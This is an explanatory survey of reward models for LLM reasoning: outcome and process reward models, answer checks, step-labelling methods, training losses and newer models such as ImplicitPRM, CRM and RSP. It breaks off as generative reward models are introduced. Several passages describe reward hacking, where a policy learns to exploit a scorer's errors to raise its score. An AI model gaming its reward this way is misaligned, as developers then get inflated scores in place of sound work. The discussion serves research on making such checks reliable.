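# Reward Models for LLM Reasoning: How They Are Used and How Far They Can Be Trusted

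## What a reward model is and why reasoning models use one

A reward model is a model trained to score what another model has written. In work on reasoning, it gives a numerical score to a solution to a mathematics, programming or science problem, or to a single step in that solution, and better work should score higher. Developers use these scores to pick one answer out of many, to decide which model-written solutions are good enough to train on, and to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and each update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The modern form of the technique dates from 2017, when researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers applied it to school mathematics in 2021. Since 2025, a much simpler tool, a program that compares the final answer with the known one, has been a serious alternative.

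### Policy, trace and reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model that writes the solutions is the policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy as a map from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each step, as a separate action. The reasoning trace is everything the policy writes on the way to its answer, and the line that states the answer usually counts as the last step. The reward is the number assigned to the trace or to one of its steps.

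*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents a reward model as a function *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) that returns a single number. The input *x* contains the problem, the trace and sometimes further context, such as a reference answer. θ stands for parameters learned from data.

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check with no learned parameters. For a mathematics problem, a short program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. For a coding problem, the check runs the submitted program against a set of tests. The result is usually 1 or 0, takes almost no compute and needs no human grader. Papers often use "verifier" for both reward models and fixed checks, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a scorer has learned parameters.

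### One solution, three scores

Suppose a policy has to solve 2(*x* + 3) = 14 and writes 2*x* + 3 = 14, then 2*x* = 8, then *x* = 4. The first line is wrong because the 2 should also multiply the 3. The second does not follow from the first, since subtracting 3 from 14 gives 11. But a correct expansion would also have led to 2*x* = 8, so the second mistake cancels the first and the final answer is correct.

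| Line written | What is wrong with it | Answer check | Outcome reward model (target) | Process reward model (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 3 = 14 | should be 2*x* + 6 = 14 | – | – | 0 |
| 2*x* = 8 | does not follow from the line above | – | – | 0 |
| *x* = 4 | nothing; the answer is right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer check compares 4 with 4 and returns 1. It would return 1 for any text that ended in *x* = 4.

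An outcome reward model (ORM) also gives one score to the complete solution, but it has no answer key and must estimate from the text whether the solution is correct. Developers commonly label the training solutions by final answer, in which case the target for this solution is 1. The score an ORM would actually give it is less certain, because Uesato and colleagues found that their ORMs' scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels used in training. They tested a single set of school word problems and warned that the effect may be specific to it. An ORM like theirs could well give this solution a low score, which would fairly reflect the flawed algebra but count as an error under the answer labels.

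A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. Under that rule, all three steps of the algebra score 0, including the last line, which has the right answer. A PRM that scored each line only on whether it follows from the one before would pass the last line, because *x* = 4 follows from 2*x* = 8.

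Reward models also differ in two ways that are independent of this distinction. A discriminative reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model first writes an assessment (here, perhaps, that the 2 was never multiplied through the bracket), and the score comes from that text. A pointwise reward model scores each response alone, while a pairwise one compares two responses and picks the better. The faulty trace should lose a pairwise comparison with a solution that expands the bracket properly and also ends in *x* = 4, even though the answer check would score the two equally.

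### From human preferences to word problems

Reward models began as a way to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as doing a good backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted those choices, and an agent then learned to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A lasting practical lesson was that the team had to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trained, partly to stop it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

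OpenAI then applied the method to language. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, trained a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This reward model predicts which response a labeller would prefer. That preference can reflect correctness, but it also reflects tone, tact and length, and a labeller may not notice an error in one line of a derivation.

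A few months earlier, a separate OpenAI project had explicitly targeted correctness. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps each, and trained what would now be called ORMs. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems only briefly, so that its solutions stayed varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. On each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score, a procedure now known as best-of-N. With enough training problems, this improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model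 size. With few training problems there was no gain, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the verifier overfitting to the correct answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

They also saw that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that these were labeled correct in their training set. The three lines of algebra above would have been labeled correct too.

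Two of their side experiments look more important now than they may have at the time. In the first, accuracy rose as the verifier had more solutions to choose from, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. They suggested that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the second, a large model writing solutions paired with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected that the verifier was often relying on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

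### Answer checks take over in mathematics and code

When training problems come with known answers, a learned reward model may not be needed. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Two months later, a result in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the approach standard. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic with a reward made of two rules, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI deliberately avoided learned reward models, both ORMs and PRMs, for the reasoning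 tasks because it considered them open to reward hacking (the policy raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors) and expensive to retrain. By October 2026, most open reasoning models were trained with RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards.

Even DeepSeek-R1 still used learned reward models for general requests, where there was no answer to check. DeepSeek trained one model on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled safe or unsafe. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

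### What an answer check cannot do

A verifiable reward checks a model's output against an answer or a test suite, so each new training problem must come with one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Some tasks also have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives theorem proving as a clear example, because the task is to produce the derivation itself.

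The check also ignores the steps, so it can reward unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the ways a small model trained on answer checks did this. The most common was to apply an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another was to test a few cases and assume a general rule. In what they call miracle steps, the correct expression appears after muddled reasoning that does not lead to it. The algebra example is most like their numerical coincidences, which they illustrate by cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

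Larger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues counted such false positives in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, all 2025 systems. The team had picked these questions because every right answer their small model gave to them rested on bad reasoning, so the counts are a poor guide to how often this happens on ordinary problems.

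A trace that looks sound may also have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters by RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut its traces short at successive points, made it answer from what was left, and measured how far the probability of its answer moved. If the probability hardly moves, the trace contributes almost nothing. Accuracy improved with training, but the trace's contribution fell on 19 tasks. They also tested whether a second model, given the trace with the answer deleted, reached the same answer with and without the question. That measure fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, with no trace, did about as well or better. The models were small, and a little supervised training on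 good traces beforehand largely fixed the problem. Rewarding answers therefore does not make the problem inevitable, but the answer check itself does not prevent it.

Formal proof is a partial exception. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every inference, so the reward does cover the steps. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found vacuous and unprovable statements in existing benchmarks.

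Checkers also make plain mistakes. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected between 7% and 14% of right ones, typically over format or notation. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. Tests for code make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests in one well-known benchmark eightyfold, measured success rates dropped by as much as 28.9%.

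A trained checker can recover many of the correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from a range of subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a trained one accepted 78.7%, though Gemini's judgments may themselves be wrong. Trained checkers also make errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Rule-based checkers are usually better for short numerical answers.

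### Where learned scorers enter

Yang and colleagues argue that whether a task needs a learned scorer depends less on its subject than on how it can be checked. Math problems with short answers can be scored without one, but those that require a written proof mostly need one. Creative writing and open-ended questions have neither a single correct answer nor a rule to test against. Other tasks can be partly checked. For example, if an instruction sets a word limit and asks for clarity, a program can check the length but not the clarity.

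Liu and colleagues classify the uses of reward models by when they are applied. The first is during inference, when a trained policy is answering questions. The case for a learned scorer is simplest here, because a new question comes without an answer key. The reward model can rank complete solutions, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, score partial solutions to guide a search, or flag faulty steps for revision.

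The second use is data construction. A policy generates many solutions, and the reward model's scores determine which solutions or steps go into the next training set. An answer key can do part of this filtering, but it would keep a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty algebra.

The third use is reinforcement learning, where the reward model's scores drive the updates to the policy. A ranking error spoils one answer, and a filtering error puts a bad example into a dataset that someone can still inspect. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the scores continuously, so if it can reliably trigger an error that raises its score, it learns to do so.

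## Training a model to score solutions and steps

A reward model for reasoning usually starts as a language model that can already process mathematics or code. Developers collect solutions, label each solution or step, and train the model until its scores match the labels. This training is fairly routine, and researchers disagree mostly about who or what should supply the labels and what a label of 1 on a single step should mean.

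### The losses

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so developers must adapt it to output a score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the final layer with two small layers that output one number, *f*. This number can take any value, and the sigmoid function σ(*f*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>) turns it into a probability *r* between 0 and 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) keeps the final layer and trains the model to predict a one-token label after each step, then uses the label's probability as the score.

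For an ORM, *r* is the estimated probability that the solution is correct. The label *l* is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −[*l* log *r* + (1 − *l*) log(1 − *r*)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each solution, because the other is multiplied by zero. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 if the label is 1 and 2.303 if it is 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The three-line algebra solution from the previous section ends in the right answer, so its label is 1. If an ORM gave it 0.1 because of the bad algebra, the loss would be 2.303, and training would push the score up.

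Preference data contains only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. It puts the probability that response A beats response B at σ(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>), where *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are their raw scores. If A is the preferred response, the loss is:

*L* = −log σ(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)

The loss is 0.127 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.127 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so a raw score from such a model has no meaning by itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for comparing two candidate steps or two partial solutions.

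A PRM applies the first of these losses at every step. If the solution has *T* steps, with a score *r*<sub>t</sub> and a label *l*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, the loss is:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> [*l*<sub>t</sub> log *r*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − *l*<sub>t</sub>) log(1 − *r*<sub>t</sub>)]

When a label is a fraction, such as 0.25, developers can use the same formula or minimise the squared error (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *l*<sub>t</sub>)² instead. The model reads the whole solution once and produces a score at the end of each step. Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If the step scores are accurate, their product is the probability that every step is correct. Other teams use the lowest step score or the last one.

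### Correctness and value

A step label can record either whether the reasoning is correct so far or how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from that point, which is called the step's value. Unlike correctness, value depends on the policy as well as the mathematics, because a stronger policy reaches the right answer more often from the same step.

The correctness label and the value differ on the second line of the algebra example. After the faulty expansion 2*x* + 3 = 14, the policy wrote 2*x* = 8. This line has a correctness label of 0, but its value is close to 1 because almost any policy can get from 2*x* = 8 to the correct answer, *x* = 4. The first line also has a correctness label of 0, but its value is low because a policy that continues correctly from it gets 2*x* = 11 and *x* = 5.5. The opposite mismatch occurs on hard problems, such as competition problems, where a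 policy may write a correct first step and still have almost no chance of reaching the answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness, and call models that predict whether a solution will reach the right answer value models. By that standard, many published "PRMs" are value models, and some ORMs partly are too. For example, Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the finished solution would have the right answer, so its score on a partial solution estimates value.

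Which quantity is more useful depends on the purpose. For judging a finished proof, correctness is what matters. For deciding which of several partial solutions deserves more computation, the chance of reaching a correct answer matters too. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a scorer that only checks the steps so far may overlook this chance. Problems arise when developers train a model on one quantity and use its scores as if they measured the other.

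### Labels from people

Human annotators can judge correctness directly. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake in each solution they reviewed. To make the most of the annotation budget, they used only problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions per problem. After they dropped unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had a small dataset of 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. They started the PRM from the weights of an already trained ORM.

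They then compared the two on new GSM8K problems. They sampled 96 solutions per problem from a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The error rate on final answers was 22.3% with a plain majority vote, 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. They also had people check the steps of 200 solutions per system that reached the right answer. The share with at least one wrong step, which they call trace error, was 11.4% with majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM.

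The last two figures are too close to show a real difference between the ORM and the PRM. The ORM's figure ranged from 0.6% if both annotators had to spot the error to 8.3% if one was enough, and the PRM's from 0.5% to 6.5%. The lowest trace error in the study, 3.4%, came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning against an ORM, probably because, as mentioned earlier, these ORMs had in effect learned to check steps. Their predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77%. But trace error was 12.4% when an ORM selected among solutions from a policy trained on final answers with almost no human-written reasoning.

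Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset of competition questions) and far more labels. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current PRM scored highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

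Labelers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, which also requires finding the first mistake. The PRM's only advantage was therefore that its labels gave the location of the first error in each wrong solution.

On 500 held-out problems with 1,860 solutions each, the PRM chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled at random, while the PRM's contained many convincing wrong solutions.

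Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions: one on the large PRM's step labels, one on its verdicts about whole solutions, and one on final-answer checks. The model trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The model trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, noticeably ahead of the one trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute that second gap to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If they are right, part of the usual gap between PRMs and ORMs comes from bad answer labels and would shrink in subjects where lucky answers are rare. The rest seems to come from step labels showing where the mistake is. This experiment is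 stronger evidence for step labels than the headline comparison, even though its labels came from a model.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Few groups can pay for 800,000 human judgements. Math-Shepherd, introduced in *Verify and Reinforce LLMs Step-by-step without Human Annotations* (2023), uses sampling instead of human annotators to label steps. Given the problem and the solution up to some step, a policy writes several continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The fraction of continuations with correct answers is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value.

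Suppose a policy writes eight continuations from the faulty line 2*x* + 3 = 14. Six carry on to *x* = 5.5. Two go back, expand the bracket properly and reach *x* = 4. The soft label is the success rate, 2/8 = 0.25. The hard label, as Math-Shepherd's successors commonly define it, is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so here it is 1. With invented but plausible counts for the other lines, the labels look like this:

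| Line | Correctness label | Continuations reaching *x* = 4 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 3 = 14 | 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2*x* = 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 4 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

A PRM trained on the hard labels would learn that nothing is wrong with this solution.

The hard label also depends on how many continuations the developer samples. If the policy succeeds from a step with probability *v*, the chance that at least one of *n* continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *v* = 0.25 and *n* = 8, that is 90%. For *v* = 0.05, it is 34% with 8 continuations and 96% with 64. Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more precise, but it also makes the hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. Sampling too few can mark a sound step in a difficult problem as wrong. With 8 continuations and *v* = 0.05, this happens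 about two times in three.

OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, aims to reduce the amount of sampling. Zheng and colleagues describe it as using a divide-and-conquer tree search to find the first error. In the simplest version of that idea, the developer samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If some succeed, the first error presumably lies later, and if none do, it lies at or before the midpoint. The developer then repeats the process on the half that should contain the error, so sixteen steps need about four rounds of sampling instead of sixteen. This assumes that a solution does not recover after its first error. In the algebra example, some continuations from the middle line would succeed, so the search would move to later steps and miss both mistakes.

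### Labels from a judge model

Another option is to ask a strong language model whether each step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues turned to this after first trying Monte Carlo labels. They had used about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from every step, but the resulting PRMs were worse at locating errors than one trained on the much smaller PRM800K.

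They then compared the sources on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores near zero. The F1 figures below are averages over four sets of problems, from grade school to olympiad level.

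| Source of step labels | Solutions | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K (easiest) | F1 on Omni-MATH (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The middle two rows make the cleanest comparison, because the solutions are the same and only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels worked better than those from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. The two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels also made different mistakes. On olympiad problems, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data caught 7.4% of errors and passed 93.8% of sound solutions, while the one trained on Qwen's data caught 12.7% and passed only 41.3%. The second pattern is what one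 would expect if policies often fail to finish hard problems from sound steps, though the experiment does not establish the cause. When the PRMs in the table picked the best of eight solutions, the differences were small and the ranking changed, with human labels behind both Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and the judge's. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues count this against best-of-N as a test of PRMs.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels marked the same step as the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

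Hard and soft labels worked about equally well when the PRM trained on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. A plausible explanation is that the filter removes most of the cases in which value and correctness disagree. Labeling the remaining steps would then be close to a yes-or-no question, and a soft label such as 0.6 on a correct step would only reflect how often the policy makes mistakes later.

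### Step scores from answer labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores without labelling steps at all. Their method, ImplicitPRM, uses two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference, π<sub>ref</sub>, and training changes the other, π<sub>θ</sub>. The reward for a complete solution *y* is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to it, times a constant β:

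*R*(*y*) = β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)]

Training uses ordinary answer labels and the cross-entropy loss from the start of this section, with *R*(*y*) as the raw score *f*. Minimizing this loss makes correct solutions more likely under π<sub>θ</sub> than under the reference, and wrong ones less likely.

The step scores then follow from how language models assign probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, and the log of a product is a sum. So *R*(*y*) splits exactly into one term per step:

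*r*<sub>t</sub> = β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub><t</sub>) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub><t</sub>)]

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is step *t* and *y*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. A step's score is positive if training made the step more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

Yuan and colleagues also show what the running total *q*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>t</sub> represents:

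*q*<sub>t</sub> = β log E[e<sup>*R*(*y*)/β</sup>]

The average E runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from step *t*. The formula holds because e<sup>*R*(*y*)/β</sup> is the ratio π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*). This ratio is the product of a ratio for the first *t* steps, which is the same for every continuation, and a ratio for the continuation. Averaging the second ratio over continuations drawn from π<sub>ref</sub> cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of π<sub>θ</sub>'s probabilities over all continuations, which is 1. The average therefore equals the ratio for the first *t* steps, and β times its log is *q*<sub>t</sub>.

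So *q*<sub>t</sub> is a kind of average of the final reward over possible endings, which makes it a value estimate. It lies between the plain mean and the maximum, approaching the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. Yuan and colleagues match the mean to soft Monte Carlo labels and the maximum to hard ones. They argue that soft labels are too pessimistic when a weak policy fails from a good step, that hard labels are too optimistic, and that a quantity in between could avoid both problems.

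That argument needs some care because the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It relates a step's score to *R*, the model's own estimate of the outcome, so if *R* is wrong about the possible endings, *q*<sub>t</sub> is wrong too. The identity also doesn't involve correctness. In a large sample of algebra solutions, the line 2*x* + 3 = 14 would mostly appear in solutions that end with the wrong answer, 5.5, so training should make it less likely. The line 2*x* = 8 would mostly appear in solutions that end with the correct answer, 4, so its score should rise even when it doesn't follow from the earlier lines.

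ImplicitPRM did well at picking answers. Trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, it beat Yuan and colleagues' own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on MATH, and extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. It was worse at locating errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) retrained ImplicitPRM on a newer 4-billion-parameter model and measured an F1 on ProcessBench of 26.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. The version trained on 197,000 solutions still chose among eight answers slightly better than a majority vote, at 68.8% against 67.8%. Answer labels are not necessarily the cause of the low F1, because the same base model, trained on the 3,200 answer labels, scored 77.7 when it wrote out its checks before giving a verdict.

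### Linking steps to the outcome

Two methods from 2026 use both kinds of label and build the connection between them into the model. Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, treats a solution as something that can go wrong at most once. The model estimates *h*<sub>t</sub>, the probability that step *t* is the point at which the solution goes wrong, given that it was fine until then. The probability that it is still fine after step *t* is a product:

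*S*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>t</sub>)

The reward for a step is log(1 − *h*<sub>t</sub>), so the rewards add up to log *S*<sub>T</sub>, the log-probability that the whole solution succeeds. If a solution has three steps with *h* values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the step rewards are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.105, and *S*<sub>T</sub> is 0.405. The second step causes most of the drop in confidence.

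For a solution with the right answer, the training loss is −log *S*<sub>T</sub>. For one with a wrong answer whose first error is at step *z*, it has two parts:

−log(1 − *S*<sub>T</sub>) − log[*h*<sub>z</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>z−1</sub>)]

Apart from the averaging over steps, the loss for right answers and the second part of the loss for wrong ones are the ordinary per-step cross-entropy on labels that stop at the first error. The product is the same one that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. CRM adds the term −log(1 − *S*<sub>T</sub>), which trains the product directly on the fact that the answer was wrong.

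Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM and the reward models they compared it with on Math-Shepherd's data. CRM's gains were small in best-of-N on MATH problems. With 32 solutions to choose from, one CRM was right 56.6% of the time and an ordinary PRM 55.2%. The gains were larger in beam search, which scores partial solutions and extends only the best few. With 100 samples, a 7-billion-parameter CRM reached 64.1%, against 60.1% for the ordinary PRM and 52.6% for ImplicitPRM. When CRM was the only reward in reinforcement learning, the policy reached 77.8% on MATH, compared with 71.6% with the ordinary PRM and 76.2% with answer checks.

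CRM still depends on labels that mark the first error in a solution. Without them, its accuracy in picking from 128 solutions was 38.2%, below the 44.8% from majority voting. Accuracy rose to 47.6% with a tenth of the labels and 55.0% with half, close to the 56.6% with all of them.

The assumption that a solution goes wrong at most once fits a short textbook answer better than the output of current reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drops it. The model estimates two probabilities at each step: α<sub>t</sub>, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and ρ<sub>t</sub>, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If *g*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, starting from *g*<sub>0</sub>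 = 1, then:

*g*<sub>t</sub> = *g*<sub>t−1</sub>(1 − α<sub>t</sub>) + (1 − *g*<sub>t−1</sub>)ρ<sub>t</sub>

Suppose the first line of the algebra has a break probability of 0.9, so that *g*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1. The policy then corrects the error by writing 2*x* + 6 = 14, for which the model estimates a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05. The new score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. If the repair probability were 0, the formula would reduce to CRM's product and the score would be 0.095.

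Step labels train *g*<sub>t</sub> wherever they exist, and answer labels train *g*<sub>T</sub>. Since *g*<sub>T</sub> depends on every earlier α and ρ, an answer label also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps. Answers that are right by luck can therefore mislead the model about steps. For example, a right-answer label on the original three lines would teach it that 2*x* = 8 is a repair. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their answer labels from a dataset that a language model had filtered to remove such cases. They trained on a fifth of PRM800K, plus three answer-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one.

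In beam search, RSP averaged about 3 points more than an ordinary PRM that Gan and colleagues trained on the same base model with both kinds of label. It led the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM by 5.6 points, but that comparison is less fair because RSP ran on a newer base model. In best-of-N, RSP and Qwen's PRM scored nearly the same, at 74.4% and 74.1%. In reinforcement learning, where RSP supplied a reward only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, the policy averaged 65.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.0% with answer checks alone. CRM did worse in these experiments than in its own paper. Even with answer labels added, it trailed the ordinary PRM trained on both kinds of label by more than 6 points in beam search.

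Gan and colleagues also retrained RSP with parts removed:

| Version | Best-of-N accuracy | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RSP | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| No repair | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 |
| Answer labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |

Answer labels alone are almost enough for choosing between finished solutions, but a model trained only on them scores nearly ten points lower at locating errors. Fan and colleagues report much the same pattern for ImplicitPRM. The model trained only on step labels did poorly, but this result is harder to interpret because it was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K.

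### What labels cost

Answer labels for the problems in this section take almost no computation. Step labels from sampling take a lot because the policy has to write so much text. In a typical case described by Yuan and colleagues, a solution with ten steps and eight continuations from each needs 80 extra generations. They estimate that their Math-Shepherd reimplementation took 38.8 times as much computation as an ORM, counting both data collection and training. The multiple is lower than 80 probably in part because continuations from late steps are short. At the Qwen team's scale of 3 million solutions and eight continuations per step, sampling takes at least 24 million generations, and several times that if solutions average several steps.

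Choosing which solutions to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that focusing on convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. They also tried updating the model that selected the solutions as labels came in, but the process was unstable and they could not find out why.

The consensus filter reduces training compute by keeping only 40% of the solutions, but it doesn't reduce labeling, because the team must first get both Monte Carlo and judge labels for all 860,000.

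## Reward models that write out their judgement

A generative reward model writes before it scores, so it can redo a calculation or test a claim in writing, which a discriminative model cannot do. This usually makes the score more accurate on mathematics and code. It also makes scoring slower and takes more compute, and the written reasons do not always support the verdict.

### From an assessment to a score

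The model receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to check the work. For the algebra example, it might point out the faulty expansion in the first line. Developers must then turn this text into a number.

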